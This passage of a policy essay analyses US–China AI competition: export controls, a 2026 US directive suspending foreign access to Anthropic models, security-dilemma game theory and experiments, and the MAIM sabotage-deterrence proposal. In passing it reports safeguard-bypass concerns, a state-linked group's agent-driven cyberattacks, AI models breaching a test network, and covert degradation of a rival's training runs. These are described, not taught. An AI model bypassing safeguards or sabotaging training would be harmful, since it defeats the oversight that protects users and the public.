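But about two weeks after Washington allowed the H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Lutnick had said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. China may have resisted the sales because it feared dependence or wanted to protect Huawei's sales. The United States also introduced its new ownership rule between the H20 concession and China's October rare-earth controls,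 so those controls may have been a response to new pressure rather than to American weakness.

Washington eased its limits again in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia H200 licenses with case-by-case review. The seller had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips, that production for China would not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer had adequate security procedures. An independent US laboratory also had to test the chips. None of these conditions required the Chinese government to limit its own AI program, so the rule gave it no incentive to do so.

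Later American measures were more restrictive, even as relations between the two presidents improved. On May 31 the Commerce Department issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licenses for advanced chips. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that this only clarified requirements in place since 2023. Four days later, China's commerce ministry nevertheless treated the guidance as another abuse of export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

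In July Beijing complained that the United States had blacklisted more than 60 Chinese companies despite the goodwill of a presidential summit in May (Seth 2026, *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*). In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety. By October 21 China's commerce ministry was objecting to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

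On November 16 Washington moved against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, with a new rule requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the company Megaspeed had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers in Southeast Asia, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker.

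China replied the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry promising "necessary steps". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

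Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after that. They held hands and promised stable relations (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but did not settle their disputes over chips. Nvidia had meanwhile stopped selling AI chips to China even where Washington allowed it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*), so the pressure on China was greater than the American rules alone required.

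### The June 2026 directive

The United States also briefly restricted AI models themselves. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the order.

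According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the controls rested partly on a rule meant to keep American technology from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Washington had a recent reason to worry about this, because in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

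However, the directive's immediate cause was domestic. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

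The directive was not well designed to pressure China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about a few countries to shut out foreigners from every country. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, so British and Canadian customers lost more than Chinese ones.

Some Americans nevertheless judged the order by its effect on the race with China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thought Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting one another off. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, estimated that month that the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

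The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, 34 days after the directive. Developers need months to train and test a model of that size, so Moonshot must have started long before Commerce wrote to Anthropic and can't have built the model in response.

The order could still affect later Chinese decisions, since it showed that Washington can cut off foreigners' access to American AI within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even America's allies should keep open-weight models in reserve, and many of the best ones are Chinese. China therefore has another reason to avoid depending on American technology, and a chance to win customers for its own.

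### What fits each model

| Move | Reply | Time taken | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Trade complaint, then limits on Micron and on two metals | 66 days to nine months | Spiral model, weakly |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Draft Chinese rules on content | About four months | Fear of a rival, but mostly domestic control |
| US memory-chip controls, December 2024 | Chinese ban on mineral sales to the US | One day | Spiral model, weakly |
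| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | US halt to H20 sales | Under three months | Both |
| US easing on H20, July 2025 | Chinese warnings about the chip, then a request for looser memory controls | About two weeks, then a month | Both |
| US ownership rule, September 2025 | Chinese rare-earth controls, then suspension by both sides | Nine days, then about a month | Spiral model at first, then neither |
| US directive on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | US withdrawal of the order | 18 days | Neither |
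| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Chinese threat of countermeasures | One day | Both |

The spiral model fits China's response to US pressure better than the deterrence model does. Beijing has not visibly cut back its AI or chip programs, and its retaliation has become faster and broader. This is only weak evidence that fear drives Beijing, because an expansionist state might also retaliate to test whether Washington would hold firm.

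The evidence that aims have widened is weaker. American controls began with chips shipped to China and now cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But the United States would have had to add rules even if its aims had not changed since 2022, because Chinese companies kept finding ways around the existing ones. China has also expanded its mineral controls without revealing any new goal. Each side has more ways to hurt the other than it did in 2022, but that does not prove that either side's aims have widened.

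The record is a poor test of whether pressure can restrain China, because most of the chip controls offer no relief in return for restraint. If Beijing stopped a military AI project, no American rule would automatically give it more chips. The clearest exception is the exchange in the fall of 2025, when each government could win relief by backing down, and both did. That exchange shows that threats and bargains can work between the two countries, but it does not confirm the deterrence model's view of what China wants, because a frightened state can also be deterred.

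Domestic politics also makes it harder to draw conclusions about motives. The Commerce Department normally writes chip rules, but it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the one of November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. The rule's timing therefore owed at least as much to a fight in Washington as to anything Beijing had just done.

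Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that China's central government presents AI as a matter of security partly to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. A Chinese warning about American containment may express real fear, but it can also help persuade a provincial government to pay for a data center. American officials cannot easily tell from the warning alone which purpose it serves.

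The deterrence model's prediction about concessions has been tested least, because China never had a long period of American restraint to exploit or reciprocate. Washington eased restrictions on chip sales in July 2025 and January 2026, but it added a major restriction within three months of the first easing and several more within a year of the second.

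## What models and experiments show about reading a rival's intentions

Frightened governments and ambitious ones often act alike, so the actions of Washington and Beijing since 2022 do not establish what either wants. Officials still have to judge the other side's intentions each time it builds up. Game theorists have worked out how much a rival's build-up should change an observer's beliefs about its intentions, and experimenters have tested whether people reason that way.

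### Why a build-up can justify fear

Van Evera's version of the spiral model depends on governments making a mistake. Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that suspicion can also grow between two states that reason perfectly.

In Kydd's model, each of two states is either a security seeker or expansionist, and knows its own type but not its rival's. Before the game starts, each gets private intelligence about its rival that is more likely to be right than wrong. Reassuring intelligence makes a state trusting, and alarming intelligence makes it fearful. Neither state knows what the other has learned, so each is unsure how frightened its rival is, as well as what its rival wants.

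The game then has two rounds. In the first, each state decides whether to arm and whether to attack. In the second, after seeing what the other did, it decides only whether to attack. Two security seekers are in danger of fighting each other only because striking first brings an advantage.

In Kydd's spiral model, expansionist states and fearful security seekers both arm, and only trusting security seekers do not. A state that sees its rival arm cannot tell whether the rival is expansionist or fearful, but it should still become more suspicious, because all expansionist states arm and only some security seekers do.

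An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much a rival's build-up should raise suspicion. Suppose that 50 of 100 possible rivals are expansionists, who always arm, and the other 50 are security seekers. If 80 percent of the security seekers arm, 90 rivals arm in total and 50 of them are expansionist, so a build-up raises the chance that a rival is expansionist from 50 to about 56 percent. If only 30 percent of the security seekers arm, 65 rivals arm in total and the chance rises to about 77 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *b* is the chance that a security seeker arms, the new estimate is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

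Faulty intelligence could explain the 30 percent. If intelligence is right 70 percent of the time, three security seekers in ten will wrongly conclude that a peaceful neighbor is expansionist, and will arm. The neighbor also has intelligence about its rival. If that intelligence was reassuring, the neighbor starts with a 30 percent estimate that its rival is expansionist, and raises it to 59 percent when it sees the build-up. If the intelligence was alarming, the estimate rises from 70 percent to 89 percent. The neighbor has reasoned correctly in either case, even though its rival may have armed only because of a false report.

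Holding back has the opposite effect, because in this example no expansionist state ever does it, so a state that does not arm must be a security seeker. Kydd found that even fearful security seekers can sometimes show their intentions this way, and that weak states and states that would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war are especially likely to try. Statements do much less to show a state's intentions. Kaiser Wilhelm II told a British newspaper that the German navy was meant for use against Japan, and Kydd notes that such claims only made relations with Britain worse.

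The 80 percent case fits AI better, and even 80 may be too low, since companies would do most of the building for profit anyway. Officials can still become too sure that a rival is expansionist if they treat every announcement as independent evidence. Ten independent build-ups, each of which a security seeker would undertake 80 percent of the time, would raise the probability that the rival is expansionist from 50 to 90 percent. But ten data centers built to meet the same commercial demand are not independent, so together they should change an observer's estimate little more than one does.

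Restraint in AI is also harder to see. Suppose American analysts would notice a secret Chinese military AI program only 60 percent of the time, and that expansionist states always start such a program while security seekers do so 30 percent of the time. If the analysts initially put the chance that China is expansionist at 50 percent, seeing no program should lower their estimate to 33 percent. It would fall to zero only if they could detect every program.

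### Restraint that an expansionist state would not copy

An expansionist state might hold back for a while to put its rival off guard, so restraint is convincing only if it is a costly signal, an act that a state with other intentions would find too expensive or risky. Kydd pointed out in 1997 that the risk has to be moderate, because even an aggressor will make a concession that has no military value, and a state that seeks only security will not make one that could ruin it.

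*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests a second model that Kydd later built around this problem. Two players meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is a security seeker, with stag hunt preferences, or an expansionist, with prisoner's dilemma preferences. Both get 0 if both race, and a player that holds back alone gets −1. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing alone, while an expansionist gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone. The model multiplies all first-round values by a factor that reflects how important the first issue is compared with the second.

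The table below shows this game's results for a state that sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is a security seeker. It assumes that a security seeker holds back in the first round, and does so again in the second only if the state also held back in the first. Each cell gives the state's average total if it holds back in the first round, then its average total if it races in that round.

| Importance of the first issue compared with the second | Security seeker | Expansionist state | Who holds back first |
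|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.67 or 0.07 | 0.60 or 0.13 | Both |
| Equal | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.33 or 0.67 | Only the security seeker |
| Four times | 0.67 or 1.33 | −0.67 or 2.67 | Neither |

When the two issues are equally important, restraint reveals a security seeker. Kydd concluded that two security seekers can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other. But the range of suitable steps narrows as trust falls. If each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, the first issue can be between two thirds and twice as important as the second. If the chance is one in ten, the first issue has to be between 20 and 25 percent as important.

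American and Chinese officials would find it hard to hit such a narrow target because they may disagree about how much a given step in AI matters. A one-year pause in the largest training runs would seem hugely risky to someone who thinks superintelligence is close and decisive, but only modestly risky to someone who thinks AI will spread slowly, like electricity. If the American government held the first view and Chinese officials held the second, the Americans might think they had made a brave offer while the Chinese saw a gesture that any government could make at little risk.

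### Testing the model with students

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's second game for money at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each, for a total of 8,046 observations. In each game, they paired players at random and told each player their own type and the odds that the other was a security seeker, which were one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between one fifth and twice as much as the second, which paid each player up to $1. Between rounds, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type.

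The players' behavior changed in the direction the model predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Restraint was better evidence of good intentions when the first round mattered more. Security seekers made up less than 60 percent of the players who held back when that round mattered least, and nearly 85 percent when it mattered most. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round if the first had been of medium importance.

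Even then, only slightly more than 40 percent of those pairs cooperated, averaged over the three levels of trust. The figure reached 54 percent when trust was high. The model had predicted that every pair would cooperate in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of the pairs ended up in a conflict neither player had wanted, even at medium stakes.

Distrust often cost players money. Security seekers raced 43 percent of the time in situations where holding back would have paid better. In one high-trust condition, holding back earned an average of 91 cents and racing earned 65. The players who raced guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who held back. Practice did not noticeably change how people played.

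The results give some support to offensive realism, the theory that states must assume the worst about one another. Some players assumed the worst, but many did not, although all faced the same incentives. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of certain people rather than something international politics forces on everyone. If so, the chance that a Chinese or American gesture succeeds depends partly on who judges it.

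People who send costly signals may also overestimate how well they work. *Professor Kai QUEK*, a University of Hong Kong page summarizing Quek's research, describes three experiments on signals of determination. Determined players were more willing to spend money to prove their determination, but their opponents did not give way as the players expected. The experiments concerned threats, so they are only indirect evidence about reassurance.

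### Imagining the rival's point of view

If people are too quick to assume the worst, an obvious remedy is to have them consider the other side's perspective, but the experimental results are less encouraging. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that this idea influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic US administrations.

In 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel survey experiments from China and the United States in which both publics showed signs of security-dilemma thinking. Kertzer writes in *Research* that this thinking was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favor escalation over cooperation. According to HKU, perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under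 threat.

Landau-Wells (2024), reviewing the experiment in *Effort versus accuracy*, points out that the effect of taking an adversary's perspective depends on what people already believe about that adversary. After seeing the same action, some respondents who took the other side's perspective wanted to escalate and others to de-escalate. This makes sense if people fill in the rival's thoughts from their own picture of the rival. An American who believes Beijing is afraid will imagine a worried Chinese official ordering a computing cluster, while one who believes Beijing wants to dominate will imagine an official planning to dominate, and may come away more alarmed than before.

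Landau-Wells tested whether people who try to understand others' fears succeed. In a survey of 839 Americans, she asked half about nine kinds of harm to learn why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. She asked the other half to guess how people worried about the issue would answer. Those who shared the worry guessed better than chance. The guesses of those who did not share it fell within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, though their misses were closer than random ones. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not improve the guesses.

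Rivals in a security dilemma disagree about the same question of whether something is dangerous, as Acheson and the Chinese did over American troops near the Yalu. An American official who thinks a US lead in AI is harmless to China may struggle to see why Beijing fears it, even after trying hard. The survey did not involve foreign rivals or any attempt to deceive, so its task should have been easier than the one officials face.

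Reminding people of conditions that are supposed to ease a security dilemma does not seem to help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about one such condition: that defensive weapons can look different from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, or that each side's fear increases the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But Jervis's argument was about the conditions themselves, and a weapon that could not be used to attack might reassure people more than a survey prompt does.

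In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph published in August by the US Army War College Press, Abbe (2026) describes a "perspective paradox": competition makes it more important to understand a rival but also strengthens the biases that prevent it. Abbe warns that taking an adversary's perspective can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel very threatened. In negotiations, perspective-taking tends to help the person who does it, but it benefits both sides only if they see the task as a joint one.

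Abbe also reviews evidence that Americans tend to explain behavior by character even when circumstances explain it better. In one line of research, Americans who knew a speaker had been paid to argue for a position still assumed the speaker believed it. The same habit would lead American officials to underestimate how often a security seeker builds data centers for ordinary commercial reasons. They would then read too much into each one, in Kydd's terms treating the 80 percent case as if it were the 30 percent case.

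Chinese observers may have some advantage here, since East Asians in these studies gave more weight to circumstances. In one experiment, people moved objects on a grid, following instructions from someone who could not see all of the objects. Sixty-five percent of the Americans asked for clarification or moved a wrong object, compared with one Chinese participant. But a similar experiment found the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, and moving objects on a grid is very different from judging a government. Abbe reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though the gap may be closing as American views become more negative. Any advantage in seeing another person's viewpoint has evidently not led Chinese observers to see American intentions more favorably.

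Abbe still wants officials to try to understand their rivals, but by seeking out evidence of what the other side thinks instead of relying on imagination, and by revising their assumptions when the evidence contradicts them. Abbe also recommends language training, hiring people who have lived in two cultures, and slowing decisions to leave time to catch errors. The Army once ran a course that taught officers to compare how each side saw itself with how the other side saw it, but the course ended in 2020.

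### Whether strength makes people feel safer

Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of power makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which leads them to see more threats. An American lead in AI may therefore not make Americans feel more secure, even if its supporters are right that it would make the United States more secure.

In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbor was about to build a nuclear bomb. All were told there was a 10 percent chance the neighbor would eventually use it against them. Some led a much stronger country with a 90 percent chance of destroying the nuclear program, while the rest led a country of similar strength with a 10 percent chance of destroying it. Those leading the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a 0-to-10 scale. The difference was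 larger among people who already thought that other countries often had aggressive intentions toward China.

Pomeroy repeated the experiment in May 2024 with 1,434 adults in the United States and added a weak country with a 5 percent chance of success. People leading the strong country were more inclined than those leading the weak one to think the neighbor had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their judgment, by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and more willing to attack, by 1.21 points.

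The willingness to attack needs no psychological explanation, since an attack with a 90 percent chance of success is more attractive than one with a 5 percent chance. The rise in perceived threat is more surprising, but it is small. It may also be partly reasonable, because a powerful country has more to lose when a weak neighbor gets nuclear weapons.

Pomeroy attributes the higher sense of threat to intuitive thinking, which the American survey measured partly by asking how urgent the situation was. People who feel threatened would call a situation urgent anyway, so that measure cannot show whether the intuitive thinking or the sense of threat came first. In a separate and more convincing experiment, Americans who had to answer quickly about a future Taiwan crisis were more likely than those with more time to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions.

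Evidence from real elites supports the same conclusion. Pomeroy reanalyzed a 2020 survey of 245 influential Russians, including officials, military officers, legislators and business people. Those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. For each additional point on an index of perceived Russian power, the odds of calling the United States a threat roughly doubled. Pomeroy also found, in American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, that a sense of American power was associated with greater fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Neither result proves that a sense of power caused the fear, since leaders who see many threats may also talk more about their country's strength.

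If Pomeroy is right, Washington could become more alarmed by each Chinese advance as the US lead grows. Beijing could also become more alarmed as China rises, since Pomeroy suggests that leaders of rising states may feel more threatened than leaders of declining ones.

Hurried officials may also lean toward the deterrence model whether or not it fits. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer studied people under time pressure, surveyed thinking styles, analyzed Cold War documents and examined Ronald Reagan's decisions. As Kertzer summarizes the results, gut thinking favored retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favored diplomacy. Firmness may still be right, and the three researchers think the instinct probably served people well in the past. But a hurried official's strong urge to stand firm is not evidence about the rival.

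### From students and the public to leaders

Students playing for a dollar and survey respondents in Beijing may not judge signals the way national leaders do. Yoder and Haynes think policymakers might follow Kydd's model more closely than students do, in which case signals would work better in real diplomacy than they did in the experiment. The available comparisons suggest that elites and the public do not differ much. Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experimental results from the two groups and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. In a separate experiment, members of Israel's parliament treated costly signals as evidence of determination, but the weight they gave those signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their experience.

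Advisers may not correct a leader's errors. Kertzer and several colleagues found in three large experiments that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favor conflict, including devaluing an offer because it comes from an adversary. In another experiment, groups formed stronger first impressions of an adversary's determination than individuals did and then changed their minds less. A Chinese gesture might therefore have less effect on the National Security Council than on any one of its members.

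The choice of advisers also matters. Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for the president's own views. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Opinions varied, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", an inflation of hawkish views. Beijing may therefore believe Washington is more uniformly hostile than it is.

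There is much less evidence about China's leaders. Surveys cover ordinary Chinese people, and the Russian survey shows how elites in another authoritarian state think, but neither shows how the Politburo interprets American moves. Party leaders have far more information than people in a survey, but they may have subordinates who are afraid to contradict them.

None of these experiments tested how people respond to news about AI. They used nuclear programs, sums of money and abstract games, and participants usually knew the odds and could see what the other side had done. Officials judging a rival's AI program don't know how likely a security seeker would be to build it or what a lead would be worth. A more direct test would show American and Chinese officials the same announcement of a computing cluster and vary whether a company or a ministry was paying for it. If the source of funding hardly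 affected their suspicions, they would be ignoring the information that, by Kydd's reasoning, should matter most.

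## Whether threats and race warnings restrain or provoke

Officials judge a rival by what it says as well as by what it builds. An American president might warn voters that China is racing to build superintelligence, threaten to sabotage any Chinese project that gets too close to succeeding, or tell everyone that AI itself is the danger. Beijing would hear all three messages, whoever they were meant for, and the spiral and deterrence models predict different responses.

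### Race warnings and the missile gap

People who warn that a rival is racing usually want a domestic policy change, such as a bigger budget or lighter regulation. In the spiral model, such a warning can be self-fulfilling, because a rival that was not racing sees it as an excuse for the bigger budget and speeds up to protect itself. In the deterrence model, keeping quiet is harmful because a public that hears no warning will not pay for its defense, and an expansionist rival sees an unprepared opponent.

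Winston Churchill's warnings in the 1930s overstated the size of the German air force, but Hitler was arming for war, and Britain would have gained by rearming sooner. The "missile gap" of about 1960, however, was a warning about a lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the next year American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Journalists and Democratic politicians, including John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Nikita Khrushchev strengthened their case by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no such build-up, but he could not publish them because the flights were secret, and he could not be certain because they had covered only part of the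 Soviet Union.

After Kennedy won the 1960 election, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, still more than the four that existed. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 more missiles. In October 1961 it announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the American lead. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built up its intercontinental missiles, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

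Most of this fits the spiral model, because a false alarm contributed to a real build-up on both sides. Khrushchev's boasts were also threats from a weak state that hoped to look strong, and they provoked the stronger one. Defenders of firmness can reply that Khrushchev was putting real pressure on West Berlin in the same years, and that American strength gave him good reason to back down over Cuba.

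Satellites could check the missile gap because it was a claim about numbers, but no photograph could disprove Jacob Helberg's 2024 claim that China was racing to AGI, because it was about Beijing's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* relies on indirect signs that no such race was under way in 2025. Governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and developers published many of their best models. Low government spending is weak evidence, because private companies pay for most AI development. The other two signs are stronger, although a secret project could exist alongside open ones.

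Warnings that China is close behind have more support than warnings that it is sprinting to AGI. Most estimates put Chinese developers only months behind American ones, so the missile gap comparison is a stronger objection to Helberg's claim than to the warning that the United States could lose its lead.

The United States continued its missile build-up after learning that the feared missile gap with the Soviet Union did not exist. By late 1961 the new missiles had budgets, contracts and a place in military plans. AI companies that have used warnings of a race with China to win contracts or lighter regulation would also have reason to keep making them if the evidence changed.

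A race warning can start a race even between states that would both rather avoid one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 from holding back alone. They then argue that the dangers of a race lower the value of racing together to 1, that doubts about whether a lead would be decisive lower the value of racing alone to 3, and that the benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint to 5. These changes make the game a stag hunt, in which a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one third. An official who puts that chance at 50 percent holds back. If a race warning persuades the same official that the chance is only 25 percent, the official races, even though the rival has done nothing new. The one-third threshold is an illustration,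 since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument relies only on the order of the values.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Jacob Stokes, who studies China at CNAS, a Washington think tank, has argued that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the US government should consider extreme measures, including striking Chinese data centers before the system is finished. In the deterrence model, if Beijing takes this as American policy, Chinese leaders who hoped to win with a sudden dash to AGI see that it would fail and give it up. In the spiral model, the same belief leads Chinese leaders who wanted only to keep up to conclude that Washington will not let them, so they hide the work and prepare to retaliate. American analysts can then see less of the program, and they interpret the secrecy as evidence of a dash.

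Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope such threats can stabilize the rivalry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so a state that saw such a project coming would try to disable it. If every state knows this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

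Under MAIM, each state's spies watch the other's AI projects. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the watching state first covertly interferes with its training, for example to make the model worse. If that fails, it can move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers or the power plants that supply them.

MAIM assumes that states care most about survival, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. The spiral model makes the same assumption, so MAIM does not depend on the deterrence model.

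The threat of sabotage could make two frightened states more willing to hold back, because being left behind would be less bad. In the stag hunt where being left behind was worth −10, the United States had to be about 92 percent sure that China would hold back. If either side can stop a lone racer four times in five, the threshold falls. A stopped racer loses its data centers and gets 1, while the state that stopped it gets 3. Being left behind is then worth 0.4 on average and racing alone is worth 1.4, so the United States needs to be only 38 percent sure that China will hold back. If sabotage works one time in five, it needs to be 87 percent sure.

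The same threat could restrain an ambitious state. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone had a payoff of 4 and mutual restraint a payoff of 3. If sabotage stops a lone racer four times in five and leaves it with 1, racing alone is worth only 1.6 on average. MAIM therefore seems to offer what Jervis wanted, a policy that does not fail disastrously if a state misjudges its rival. But these calculations leave out the chance that sabotage leads to war.

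### What the threat needs in order to work

MAIM requires each state to be able to see and damage the other's projects and to make believable threats. Both must also know what would trigger an attack. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

Delaney thinks China could probably follow American progress, because American developers are unlikely to keep out Chinese spies. But Chinese leaders might still misjudge where the work was heading, especially if they doubted that current methods could produce superintelligence. If progress is very fast, China has no time to react, and if it is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

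In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, the political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could do enough damage. He argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Iran did bomb Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but those countries are near Iran and have no nuclear weapons.

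Delaney replies that a few places hold much of the computing power, and that moving it underground or spreading it out would take years and a lot of money. A saboteur might also only need to convince American officials that someone had tampered with their models, since the officials would then hesitate to use those models in war. The British tests in which AI models broke into a well-secured network make cyber sabotage look more feasible than it did in 2025, although nobody was defending that network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to help defenders as well, by finding and repairing flaws in the projects that states most want to protect.

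MAIM becomes more dangerous if AI projects are well defended against hacking and sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state unable to use either against a project would have only missiles left. A country that relied on MAIM would therefore have to leave its own AI partly exposed. Delaney accepts this and suggests that MAIM's supporters should oppose the strongest protection against hackers and favor data centers far from cities.

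Under MAIM, protecting American models against theft would no longer be harmless to China. It would take nothing from China, but it would weaken China's ability to stop the United States from racing ahead, much as a missile shield would weaken its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

A state must also convince its rival that it would carry out the threat. Chinese leaders would have to expect American retaliation for any attack on American soil. American radar operators could not tell whether an incoming long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead, so even a conventional strike would be extremely risky. American officials might therefore assume that a Chinese threat to attack was a bluff.

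*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, the temptation to sabotage will exist whatever anyone thinks of MAIM, and governments can only try to manage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate and letting them see into data centers. The argument that rivals will be tempted to sabotage is a good reason to prepare for it, but does not show that fear of sabotage will restrain anyone.

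A clear red line is the hardest condition to meet. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, also treats a clearly communicated line as necessary and finds that the current proposal falls short of stable deterrence. Such a line is hard to draw for AI because projects grow in steps. If a developer made its training runs 20 percent larger every two months, they would be almost three times their original size after a year, though no single increase would seem worth a war.

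Delaney sees two ways around this. A rival that does not know exactly where the line is may keep well away from it, and a state can show where the line is by starting with minor sabotage. But minor sabotage shows this only if the victim recognizes it as sabotage. Large training runs also fail by accident, so American engineers might mistake a covert Chinese attack for a software fault, fix it and continue, or they might blame China for an accidental fault.

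Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's standing as a great power. If it did, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would give way. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a chance for each way the threat could fail:

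| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not delay the American project much | 28% |
| China delays the project and the United States does not give way | 17% |
| China delays the project and the United States gives way | 25% |

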